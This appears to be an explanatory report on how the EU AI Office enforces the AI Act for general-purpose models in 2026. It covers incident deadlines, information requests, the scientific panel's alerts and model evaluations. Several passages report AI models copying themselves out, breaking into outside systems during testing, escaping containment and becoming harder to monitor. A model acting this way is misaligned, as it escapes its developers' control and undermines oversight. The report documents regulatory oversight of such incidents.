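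Suppose a company that has just signed the Code decides on 1 January to train the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which exceeds the threshold. It must notify the Commission by 15 January. If it notifies on that day, it must approve its framework by 12 February and give the Office a copy about a week later. If it releases the model on 1 July, the model report is due that day and the first six-monthly update around New Year. The Office would have known about the model for more than five months by the release, but it might not see the final safety case until that day.

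### Serious incidents

Article 55 does not say how many days "without undue delay" allows for reporting a serious incident. The Code sets deadlines according to the harm, counted from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
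| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The same deadlines apply if the company has good reason to suspect that its model caused the harm, or if the model caused it indirectly. Only exceptional circumstances justify missing them. The initial report describes what happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved and what the company is doing about it. If the incident continues, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. It has 60 days after resolving the incident to send a final report, which must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI has already filed incident reports with the Office.

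Near misses have no deadline of their own. If a model tries to copy itself to an outside server and fails, the provider may not have to file an incident report, although it may have to update its model report. Providers that did not sign the Code have to meet only the Act's general standard of reporting without undue delay, but the Office could still use the Code's deadlines as a guide to what counts as undue delay.

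### The compliance dialogues

The Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers of the most advanced models since August 2025. According to the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these dialogues are meant to assess compliance, answer questions and improve how providers assess and reduce risks. They are informal and differ from the "structured dialogue" in the Act, which the Office may open before it formally demands information.

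During the first year, before its enforcement powers started, the Office could only talk to providers. The Commission has chosen to continue these dialogues, which it calls "a first tool of choice", and said before August 2026 that it would, if anything, intensify them. It intends to use formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient, but has not said how long a provider may take to fix a problem before it does so. It has also promised to enforce full compliance with fines from August 2026. These statements are compatible, but together they suggest that a cooperative provider's first shortcoming will normally lead to a conversation.

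Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to apply the Code consistently, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A group like this can settle a question once for the whole industry, such as how much detail a model report needs. It also gives the companies under supervision regular influence over how the Office interprets the Code.

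Beginning with dialogue makes sense because the Office can raise a concern while a model is still in training, when changes are easiest to make, and without a decision from higher up in the Commission. Dialogue also suits the Office's workload. If the drafters' estimate of five to 15 providers is right and each has one leading model on the market, the six-monthly rule alone could produce ten to 30 updated reports a year. The safety unit's 36 or so staff also have to read the reports on new models and follow up incidents. The drafters wanted the unit to grow to 100 staff, and observed that its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines and that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. Regular conversations with the companies' engineers can teach the staff a lot about those developments.

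The main disadvantage is that outsiders can hardly judge the results. The Commission's account of the first year does not name any company, give the number of meetings or identify any safety practice that changed as a result. The dialogues may have prevented serious problems, or providers may have conceded very little. Informal answers also carry less legal weight. The Act allows fines for false or misleading replies to a formal request for information but has no separate penalty for misleading the Office in a meeting.

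### What signing the Code changes

The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep the commitments in the Code. It says their openness earns them "increased trust". Signatories can withdraw at any time. A company that leaves out a chapter loses the benefit of signing for the duties in that chapter. xAI left out the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it has to show by other means that it complies with those rules.

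A provider that has not signed the voluntary Code, such as Meta, has to tell the Office what measures it has taken and explain why they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares these measures with the ones in the Code. Such providers may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office knows less about how they work.

The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned that this could create a "two-tier system", in which signatories had a year of protection even if they broke the rules and other companies had none. The difference was smaller in practice, since the Commission could not fine anyone during that year. It would matter if the Commission later pursued a company for something it did in that year, because the Commission had promised to assume good faith only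 for signatories.

The closer scrutiny of non-signatories is easier to defend, because the Office would have to ask them for information that signatories have already volunteered. The scrutiny would become unfair only if the Office trusted signatories without reading what they sent, or penalised other companies for using methods that work equally well. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* describes the Office's approach as collaborative, staged and proportionate. It says providers should engage with the Office proactively if they want this treatment, advice that applies to non-signatories too.

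### Reliance on the providers' own accounts

At nearly every step, the provider supplies the facts and makes the first judgement. It estimates its own compute, sets its own limits for acceptable risk, runs most of the tests and decides whether its model contributed to an incident. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) criticise this reliance on self-regulation. They write mainly about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human oversight. They argue that disclosure by providers does not solve the problem of responsibility for an agent being spread over several companies, and that occasional oversight leaves regulators poorly equipped to step in when an agent causes trouble.

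The second objection applies to the Code's six-monthly reports, although the Code also requires updates when a model changes materially. The random samples make it harder to present only flattering results, and the Office can ask for more of them. Signatories must also keep detailed records of a model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after its release, in case the Office wants to see them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". This is a fair defence of the Code, but even with higher standards, the Office needs independent tests or other sources of information to know whether a particular report is accurate.

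Outside researchers can add to the AI Office's supervision by checking public documents. As enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin looked for the required training-data summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found one for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, for example, but none for GPT 5.6 Sol. This is not necessarily a breach, because OpenAI might not need a second summary if Sol is built on Luna. The lab also found that xAI's summary for its Grok model did not mention removing child sexual abuse material from the training data.

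Outsiders cannot examine safety frameworks and model reports as the AI Office can. Signatories must publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. Some secrecy is justified because a full report could help an attacker, but the summaries leave out much of the evidence an independent researcher would need to challenge a company's conclusions.

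### Complaints and whistleblowers

The Office has three reporting channels for people other than the provider. The whistleblower channel opened well before enforcement began, on 24 November 2025 according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission established Artificial Intelligence Act whistleblower tool*. The Code's safety chapter drafters had called for such a channel in July 2025.

The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises. They can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They should receive feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, on what the Office has done, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower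 Tool*. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. This channel could be the best check on a misleading model report, because employees may know about test results that the company left out. However, many employees of the leading laboratories work in the United States, where EU protection would probably do little for someone who lost their job.

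Under Article 89, companies that build products on another company's model can complain that the model's provider has broken any of its duties, from documentation to the management of systemic risk. They must identify a contact point at the provider, describe the facts and state which rules they believe the provider broke, with reasons. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to email a signed form and explain why they qualify as a "downstream provider".

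These companies cannot complain anonymously. The Commission promises confidentiality, but the provider can gain access to the file when it defends itself, and the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the case. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* suggests that this will affect how often companies use the channel. A start-up whose product depends on a single model has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the model's provider.

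Any person or organisation can use the third channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but only to complain about AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot that does not identify itself as a machine. Complainants must give their names, describe the alleged breach in detail and say which country it happened in. With their consent, the Office can pass the complaint on to a national authority. The Commission says it will tell people who use either complaint channel if their case falls outside its remit, but it does not promise to investigate.

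The complaint tool expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model providers. Members of the public therefore cannot use it to report a missing training-data summary or a dangerous model, and authors cannot use it to report a company they suspect of training a model on pirated books. They can write to the Office or publish their findings, as the AI Accountability Lab did, but only companies that build on a model have the right to complain about it under Article 89.

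## Requests for information and their first use

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand information that a provider has not volunteered. The Commission first used this power in late August 2026, three weeks after it took effect, by sending requests to more than 30 companies.

### What the Commission may ask for

Under Article 91 (SpringLex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024), the Commission may ask for the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, such as technical descriptions and test results. It may also ask for "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, which could include security audits, contracts with outside evaluators or records of how the company decided to release a model. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach, and it can request information from any provider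 of a general-purpose model, whether or not the model poses systemic risk. It can also send a request on behalf of the scientific panel if the panel gives good enough reasons.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand information only from a model's provider, not from the cloud company that hosts the model or the outside laboratory that tested it. In competition cases, the Commission can also demand information from customers and rivals of the company under investigation and compare their accounts. Under Article 91, it has only the provider's account unless others volunteer information.

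Before sending a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, but the provider cannot insist on one. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Under the Act, the Commission decides how long the deadline is.

The provider or its EU representative must then supply the information. A company answers through the people legally authorised to represent it. Its lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete.

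Two limits from competition law probably also apply here. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can compel a company to hand over facts and documents, even incriminating ones, but cannot make it admit an infringement. The Commission could therefore ask an AI company when it learned of an incident, but not whether it reported the incident too late. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court annulled a very long questionnaire because the Commission had explained its purpose too vaguely. By then the Commission had been investigating the cement industry for more than two years and could have been more precise. A general explanation would be easier to defend in a first round of questions.

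### How the Commission must protect the answers

Article 78 obliges the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets, intellectual property and source code. It allows for the exceptions in EU trade secrets law, which include exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. They must protect it against cyberattacks and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. The current wording of the article is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

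These rules restrict what the Commission does with a company's secrets. A provider can object that the Commission does not need a particular document, but cannot withhold it merely because it is commercially sensitive.

Other authorities may also see some of the answers. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help. The Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The Commission may also exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements. If a case could end in a fine, a separate regulation governs who may see the file and how the Commission protects secrets in it. That regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing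 Act*.

Journalists and researchers are unlikely to obtain the answers to these requests. They can apply under the EU's law on public access to documents, but that law allows the Commission to refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation.

Protecting companies' answers from hackers matters as much as keeping them confidential. One of the Commission's questions in August was how companies prevent the theft of their models, and a thorough answer would help someone trying to steal one. A break-in at the Commission could expose the defences of several developers at once.

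### "Simple" requests and binding decisions

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026). Mätzler is a partner at Prighter, which represents providers of general-purpose models in the EU.

In competition law, the Commission can make a request for information either as a simple request or by formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. A decision obliges the company to answer completely and on time. If it doesn't, the Commission can fine it and add a penalty for each day of delay. The company can challenge the decision in court.

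The Commission also requests information in two stages under the Digital Services Act. In March 2024 it asked Microsoft about the risks of generative AI features in the Bing search engine. Two months later it sent a legally binding request that gave the company ten days to comply (European Commission, *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act*, 2024).

Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, with no separate binding decision. Under it, the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to do so. On this wording, a request about a model is binding from the start, whatever its title.

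In July 2026, the omnibus gave the Office a choice between a simple request and a decision, but only for the AI systems under its exclusive supervision. The Office can therefore use either form to ask about ChatGPT as an application, but it uses Article 91 for questions about the model behind ChatGPT.

| | Request about a model (Article 91) | Simple request about a system (Article 75a) | Decision about a system (Article 75a) |
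|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Possible fine for silence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Possible fine for a misleading answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Possible daily penalties for delay | No | No | Yes |

In practice, the Commission may treat Article 91 as if it also had two stages. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that does not answer can expect a second request, and risks a fine if it ignores that one too. This would give companies a warning, but would let a reluctant one delay by ignoring the first request.

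The Commission has not published the letters, so it is unclear whether "simple" has any legal effect. Officials may just have used a familiar heading. If the letters described a reply as voluntary, however, the Commission would have trouble fining a company for not replying.

### The August 2026 round

Mätzler dates the requests to Monday, 24 August 2026. Two days later, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The same day, a Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

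Some later accounts, including one by the news site Forkast, date the requests to 29 August, but Euractiv and Borak had reported them three days earlier. The mistake may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Agence France-Presse quoted in a report that The Star ran as *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission confirmed the round again on 1 September, which may have added to the confusion.

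The requests had two strands. One concerned safety and security, particularly of the most advanced models, and the other copyright and transparency. Virkkunen told Euractiv what the Commission wanted to know about safety:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
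- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

These questions closely follow the duties in Article 55. Mätzler likewise reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about that article.

The copyright requests were partly a response to gaps the Office already knew about. Virkkunen said they went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Office had struggled for months to get this information. In March 2026, an official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the summaries, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026).

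Borak applies the figure of 30 to the whole round of requests, while Euractiv says that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and gives no number for safety. Both can be right if nearly every recipient got the copyright questions and a smaller group also got the safety questions. That would also fit the Code of Practice drafters' estimate that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. The Commission has not said how many companies it questioned about safety.

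### Whether the leading laboratories were among the recipients

Forkast names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients, but the Commission has refused to identify the companies. Euractiv asked those three, as well as Meta and Mistral, whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. Virkkunen confirmed only that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests. She said the safety questions had not gone to every provider, because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months.

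The news service Agence Europe also reported that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore less likely to have received the safety questions, since the Commission said it was in close contact with both. The Ukrainian news site Kurs reports in *More than 30 AI companies were covered* that these contacts concerned the cybersecurity risks of the two companies' models, and that the Commission would not say whether either company was on the list.

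By 14 October, the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures about security incidents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. These requests may have been part of the August round, but their date is unclear. If they came later, the Office had probably relied on voluntary disclosures about safety until then. Even in that case, both companies could have received the copyright questions in August, since a company can cooperate on security but be slow to describe its training data.

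There is even less evidence about Google. Meta is a plausible recipient because it did not sign the Code, and the Commission had warned that companies outside the Code could expect more requests. The large Chinese developers are plausible recipients for the same reason, and Borak's report mentions companies in Asia. But nobody has confirmed that any of these companies received a request.

### What the requests can establish

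Before enforcement began, Christoph wrote that the Office could either routinely question all signatories of the Code, which would reveal gaps before they became accepted practice, or wait until something went wrong. The August round is much closer to the first approach. The Office questioned companies on three continents within weeks of gaining the power, without accusing any of them of a breach. According to Agence France-Presse, the requests are a preliminary step that may or may not lead to a formal investigation. Borak (2026) had reported in July that the Office was expected to begin with issues common to all providers, such as safety and security.

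The summer's hacking incidents made the safety questions more urgent, but they do not explain the whole round of requests. The copyright questions were unrelated to the incidents, and the safety questions Virkkunen described did not closely match them. She mentioned the theft of models and the monitoring of models after release, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July that their models broke into outside systems during testing.

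The baseline is uneven, however, because the Office left out some companies that it was already talking to, although Christoph had suggested asking all signatories. The Office has formal answers from some providers and informal ones from others, and it can fine a company for misleading it only in a formal answer. If the August safety questions did not go to OpenAI and Anthropic, the Office had weaker legal assurances from two of the most important laboratories than from some much smaller companies until it sent the two their own formal requests.

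The copyright strand should produce results sooner, because anyone can check whether a company has published a summary of its training data, and a company can visibly correct the problem by publishing one. Models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so some recipients may have a valid reason for not having published a summary yet. In those cases, the AI Office can at least use the request to establish when the company released the model and which deadline applies.

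Safety claims are harder to verify. Documents can show that a company has no plan for monitoring misuse, or that it ignored an evaluator's warning. The Office can also compare companies' answers and ask why one company's precautions are so much weaker than another's. But a company's description of its security will not show whether that security would stop a skilled thief. A contract can prove that outside evaluators had access to a model for a week, but not that a week was long enough to find its most dangerous abilities. To find that out, the Office would need to test the model or hear from the evaluators, whom it cannot question under Article 91.

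By early December 2026, the Commission had not published the deadlines for this round of requests or any of the replies, and no refusal had become public. Mätzler draws lessons from how companies handled the requests, which suggests that at least some had replied. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which includes business and civil society representatives, on its enforcement work on 16 November.

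Confidentiality only partly explains why the Commission did not publish the recipients' names or deadlines. Article 78 protects trade secrets in a company's answers, but names and deadlines are hardly trade secrets, and the Commission published both when it questioned Microsoft about Bing. It may have withheld them in August because the questions were routine and naming a company can look like an accusation. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell which companies answered on time or whether the Office had to ask any of them twice.

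## The scientific panel and its qualified alerts

A scientific panel of 60 outside experts advises the AI Office and can formally warn it about a particular model, so the Office does not have to rely only on providers for information about models. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works.

Most of the panel's tasks are advisory. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), it helps develop methods and benchmarks for evaluating models and advises on which models to classify as posing systemic risk. National authorities can also ask for its help, although the AI Office decides whether each request is necessary and proportionate. Unlike the Act's other two advisory bodies, the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, the panel can issue a "qualified alert",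 a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

### The members

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts between August 2025 and August 2026, before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, but the Commission did not announce the appointments until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to issue alerts for the first ten months of that period.

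Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas listed in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The areas include evaluating models, cyberattacks, measuring training compute and protecting models against theft. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. The Commission keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants to fill vacancies.

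At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of countries in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Each country in the area should have between one and three members, if it has suitable candidates and the panel still covers the necessary expertise. The Commission must prefer candidates of the underrepresented gender when candidates are equally qualified.

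The list published by the European Commission has 49 EEA nationals, one more than the minimum. Every EU country has at least one member, and Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three each. The other 11 members include two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The minimum is based on citizenship, not residence, so EEA citizens living elsewhere count towards it. Mantas Mazeika, for example, counts as Lithuanian but works for the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation that announced his appointment in *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026).

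The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës, who has led the think tank The Future Society, as vice-chair. Under the panel's rules, members recommend candidates for these posts by simple majority and the Commission appoints them.

Most members are academics, and several already knew each other. According to the University of Cambridge, five are current or former members of one of its research centres, including Ó hÉigeartaigh. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced the selection of three more. People who have worked together can start quickly, but they may share assumptions about which risks matter most.

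### Ties to AI companies and campaigners

During their term, members may not be employed by a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare anything that could reasonably cast doubt on their impartiality, including the interests of their spouse, children and parents. The declaration form covers jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and research funding from the past five years, as well as current investments. The Commission publishes the declarations.

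Former employees of AI companies can join the panel. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls at Google DeepMind. Excluding former employees would deprive the panel of members who know from experience how a laboratory tests a model and decides to release it. The risk is that they still have friends at their former company or hold a grudge against it. Disclosure does not remove these ties, though it helps others judge them.

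The rule is less clear about members whose employers work for AI companies. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. The ban on contracts applies to the expert, and the Commission has not specified in its rules whether an employer's contract counts. The form includes a question about financial support for an applicant's research organisation, so the Commission should at least know about such arrangements. The same problem would arise with many of the best evaluators, because few outsiders can test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation.

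A company facing an alert might object to panel members' ties to organisations other than providers, or to their public views on enforcement. Uuk reports that in November 2026 The Future Society and two other organisations urged EU leaders to follow up the Commission's information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Another panel member argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) that an incident involving OpenAI's models was reportable under the Act. Members must act impartially, but the specific ban on employment and contracts covers only providers. Public views on enforcement do not show that a member would misjudge the evidence about a particular model, but a provider could obviously cite them in court.

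### How an alert works

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. The first ground can apply to a model that has never been classified as posing systemic risk. The second covers, for instance, a model that has exceeded the compute threshold without its provider notifying the Commission. The panel does not have to prove its suspicion before issuing the alert.

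An alert then goes through these steps:

1. Panel members draft the alert. They can do so at any time on their own initiative, without permission from the Office.
2. The panel votes. At least a simple majority of all members must agree, which means 31 of 60. Because the rule counts members and not votes cast, abstaining normally has the same effect as voting against.
3. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure online interface. The alert must give a contact point at the provider, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons. The panel can add other information, including evidence its members have gathered themselves. It can later correct or withdraw the alert.
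4. The Office assesses the alert within two weeks of receiving it in complete form. If the Office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it.
5. The Office decides whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, which cover information requests, evaluations and corrective measures. If it decides not to, it must close the alert.
6. If the Office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board. The panel's secretariat, in consultation with the chair, then appoints a lead member, called a rapporteur, and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures.

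The two-week limit applies to the decision whether to act. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish an evaluation or order a provider to fix a problem. The two-week limit also does not cover designating the model as posing systemic risk, because the Commission does that under Article 52.

An alert therefore requires the Office only to read it, decide whether to act, and keep the Board informed of any measures. The provider has no new duties until the Commission takes a further step. Article 90 says only that the Commission "may exercise the powers" it has. It could use most of them without an alert, as it did when it sent its first information requests in August 2026.

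An alert still gives the Commission an expert justification for examining a model, which could help if the provider later claims the examination was arbitrary. The Act also specifically mentions alerts as a reason to evaluate a model for systemic risks and as a possible basis for designation. As adopted in 2024, Article 52 links designation to alerts on the first ground, even though the second is the one about classification. This should not matter much, since the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

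### How the panel gets evidence

Members can test publicly available models, read published research and talk to other specialists. They can also hold hearings with companies and other outside parties. If at least three members want a hearing, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. The Commission must publish who took part and what the panel concluded, so a hearing is a poor way to investigate a dangerous weakness that nobody has fixed.

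To get a provider's internal documents, the panel must ask the Commission to request them under Article 91. Only a rapporteur can submit the panel's request, and at least a third of the members, or 20 of 60, must approve it. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The Office has two weeks to process a complete request. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. It must also report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and its decisions.

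Members can draft an alert on their own initiative without the Commission's permission, but they apparently cannot ask for a provider's documents unless the Commission has appointed a rapporteur.

If the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see them, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use them only for the stated purpose and explain how the group will keep them confidential. The Office can withhold the documents if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk.

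These precautions make sense for details of how to defeat a model's safeguards, but they complicate the vote on an alert. At least 28 of the 31 members who must support it will not have seen the provider's documents. They will have to trust three colleagues, who may be unable to repeat exactly what they read. An alert based on tests that any member can rerun should be easier to pass.

| Step | Members needed (of 60) | What the Commission controls |
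|---|---|---|
| Draft an alert | No minimum | Nothing |
| Ask for a hearing | 3, through the chair | The organisation of the hearing |
| Request a provider's documents | A rapporteur, with the approval of 20 | Appointing the rapporteur, sending the request and granting access |
| Issue an alert | 31 | Whether to act on the alert |

### A hypothetical alert

Suppose that in March 2027 a panel member who studies cyberattacks tests a new model that anyone can download. The model finds and exploits weaknesses in software used by many European hospitals almost as well as the best models do. Its developer says training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold, and has not notified the Commission.

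On 1 March, the member shows the results to other members, and two of them repeat the tests successfully. They could draft an alert immediately on the first ground, since they have evidence of a concrete risk. But they suspect that the developer left a second round of training out of its figure, and they want to see its compute records and safety tests.

The Commission agrees to appoint the three as rapporteur and contributors. By 15 March, 20 members support them and they submit a request for the documents. The Office approves it on 29 March, and the Commission gives the developer four weeks to reply. The documents arrive on 26 April. They show that total training compute was 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and that the developer's own testers had noticed the model's hacking abilities before its release.

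The three now have both grounds for an alert. The panel votes on 10 May. If 45 members take part and 29 support the alert, it fails, even though almost two-thirds of those voting are in favour. With 31 votes it passes. The panel submits the alert on 12 May, and the Office has until 26 May to decide. If the Office asks a further question on 24 May and the panel answers on 2 June, the deadline moves to 16 June.

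The Office could then respond in several ways:

- It could close the alert, for example because older software can find the same weaknesses and the model adds little to the danger.
- It could ask the developer for more information about its safeguards and about who uses the model.
- It could evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
- It could ask the developer to bring the model into compliance with the Act or reduce the risk. For a model that people have already downloaded, this would come too late to prevent all misuse.
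- It could treat the model as posing systemic risk, because its compute exceeds the threshold. If the total had remained at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission would have had to designate the model using the criteria in Annex XIII.

The request for documents takes up most of the three and a half months between the first test and the final deadline. Without it, the panel could in principle have voted within days and received a decision in March. In an emergency, members would do better to send an alert based on their own tests and leave the Commission to demand the documents. They could also telephone the Office, which can start asking questions without an alert.

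### The panel's work in 2026

The panel first met between its appointment in June and the beginning of August. The European Commission, in a statement issued just before its enforcement powers began, said the panel had met "recently" but gave no date.

A series of incidents in which AI models escaped their developers' control then brought the panel into the Office's enforcement work. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen about these incidents. They also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and whether developers can still effectively monitor what their models are doing.

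After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices. Uuk reports that the Commission also asked about claims that new models are harder to monitor, a subject the panel had discussed on 9 October. It is unclear which questions came from the panel.

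This is a more modest role than issuing an alert, but it was probably more useful. The Commission already knew about the incidents and was in contact with both companies, so an alert would have added little. It needed precise questions that a company could not easily answer with generalities, and specialists who have spent years testing models are well placed to write them.

The panel apparently issued no alerts in its first six months. The Commission's account of the November meeting and its page on the panel do not mention one, and no reports of one had appeared by early December. But an alert may have gone unpublished. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they contain confidential information, and it is unclear from its rules whether this applies to alerts.

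The panel first met in person on 23 November, in Brussels, with some members joining online. The Office updated members on its enforcement work and invited them to suggest topics. Members then discussed the scope of their first projects, on evaluations, cyber risks, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. So almost six months after its appointment, the panel was still planning much of its regular work. Earlier that month, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës had met the AI Board and the Advisory Forum to discuss how the three bodies could work together.

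### Dependence on the AI Office

Panel members may not take instructions from anyone, including the Commission. But the Commission chose them, decides whether to renew their terms, and appoints the rapporteurs. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the panel's secretariat. The secretariat manages members' conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure.

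Pay also gives the Commission influence over the panel. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the Office has requested, and reimburses members' travel expenses. But a member who spends weeks preparing an alert on their own initiative is not entitled to pay, which makes it easier for the panel to answer the Office's questions than to raise its own. Many members are also busy with other work. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for example, co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Reaching 31 votes could be slow if many members have little time to study the evidence.

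By early August 2026, the Office had appointed one of the panel's members, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission. He was still listed as a panel member in November. The rules on independence specifically exclude people who work for providers, but not people who work for the Commission. Abate can explain the Office's needs to the panel and the panel's needs to the Office. But if he voted on an alert, he would be helping to decide whether to warn the organisation he advises. He could abstain, but alerts need a majority of all members, so his abstention would make an alert slightly harder to pass.

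The Commission cannot veto the panel's alerts or stop members from drafting them or voting for them. Members with permanent university posts do not depend on the panel for their income, and dismissing them for an unwelcome opinion would also be difficult. The Commission's rules allow membership to end if a member resigns or breaches the requirements of independence and confidentiality. The 2025 call for applications mentions another reason, that a member can no longer contribute "effectively" to the panel's deliberations. This is vague enough to be abused, but a call for applications cannot override the regulation.

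A greater weakness is that the Office could close an alert without anyone outside the Commission and the panel finding out. When it refuses to request documents for the panel, it must explain why and report the decision to the AI Board. The rules have no similar requirement for closing an alert. Panel members could object publicly, but their duty of confidentiality might prevent them from describing the evidence. The Commission could correct this by publishing a short notice of every alert and the reason for closing it, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed.

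## Evaluating a model and getting access to it

The Commission can have a model tested when documents are not enough to determine whether the model is safe or its provider complies with the law. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to examine it.

### The two grounds and the procedure

The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds on which the Office may evaluate a model. The first is to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if the information the Office obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. This ground covers any general-purpose model. For example, if a provider's answers left out important test results, the Office could run the tests itself.

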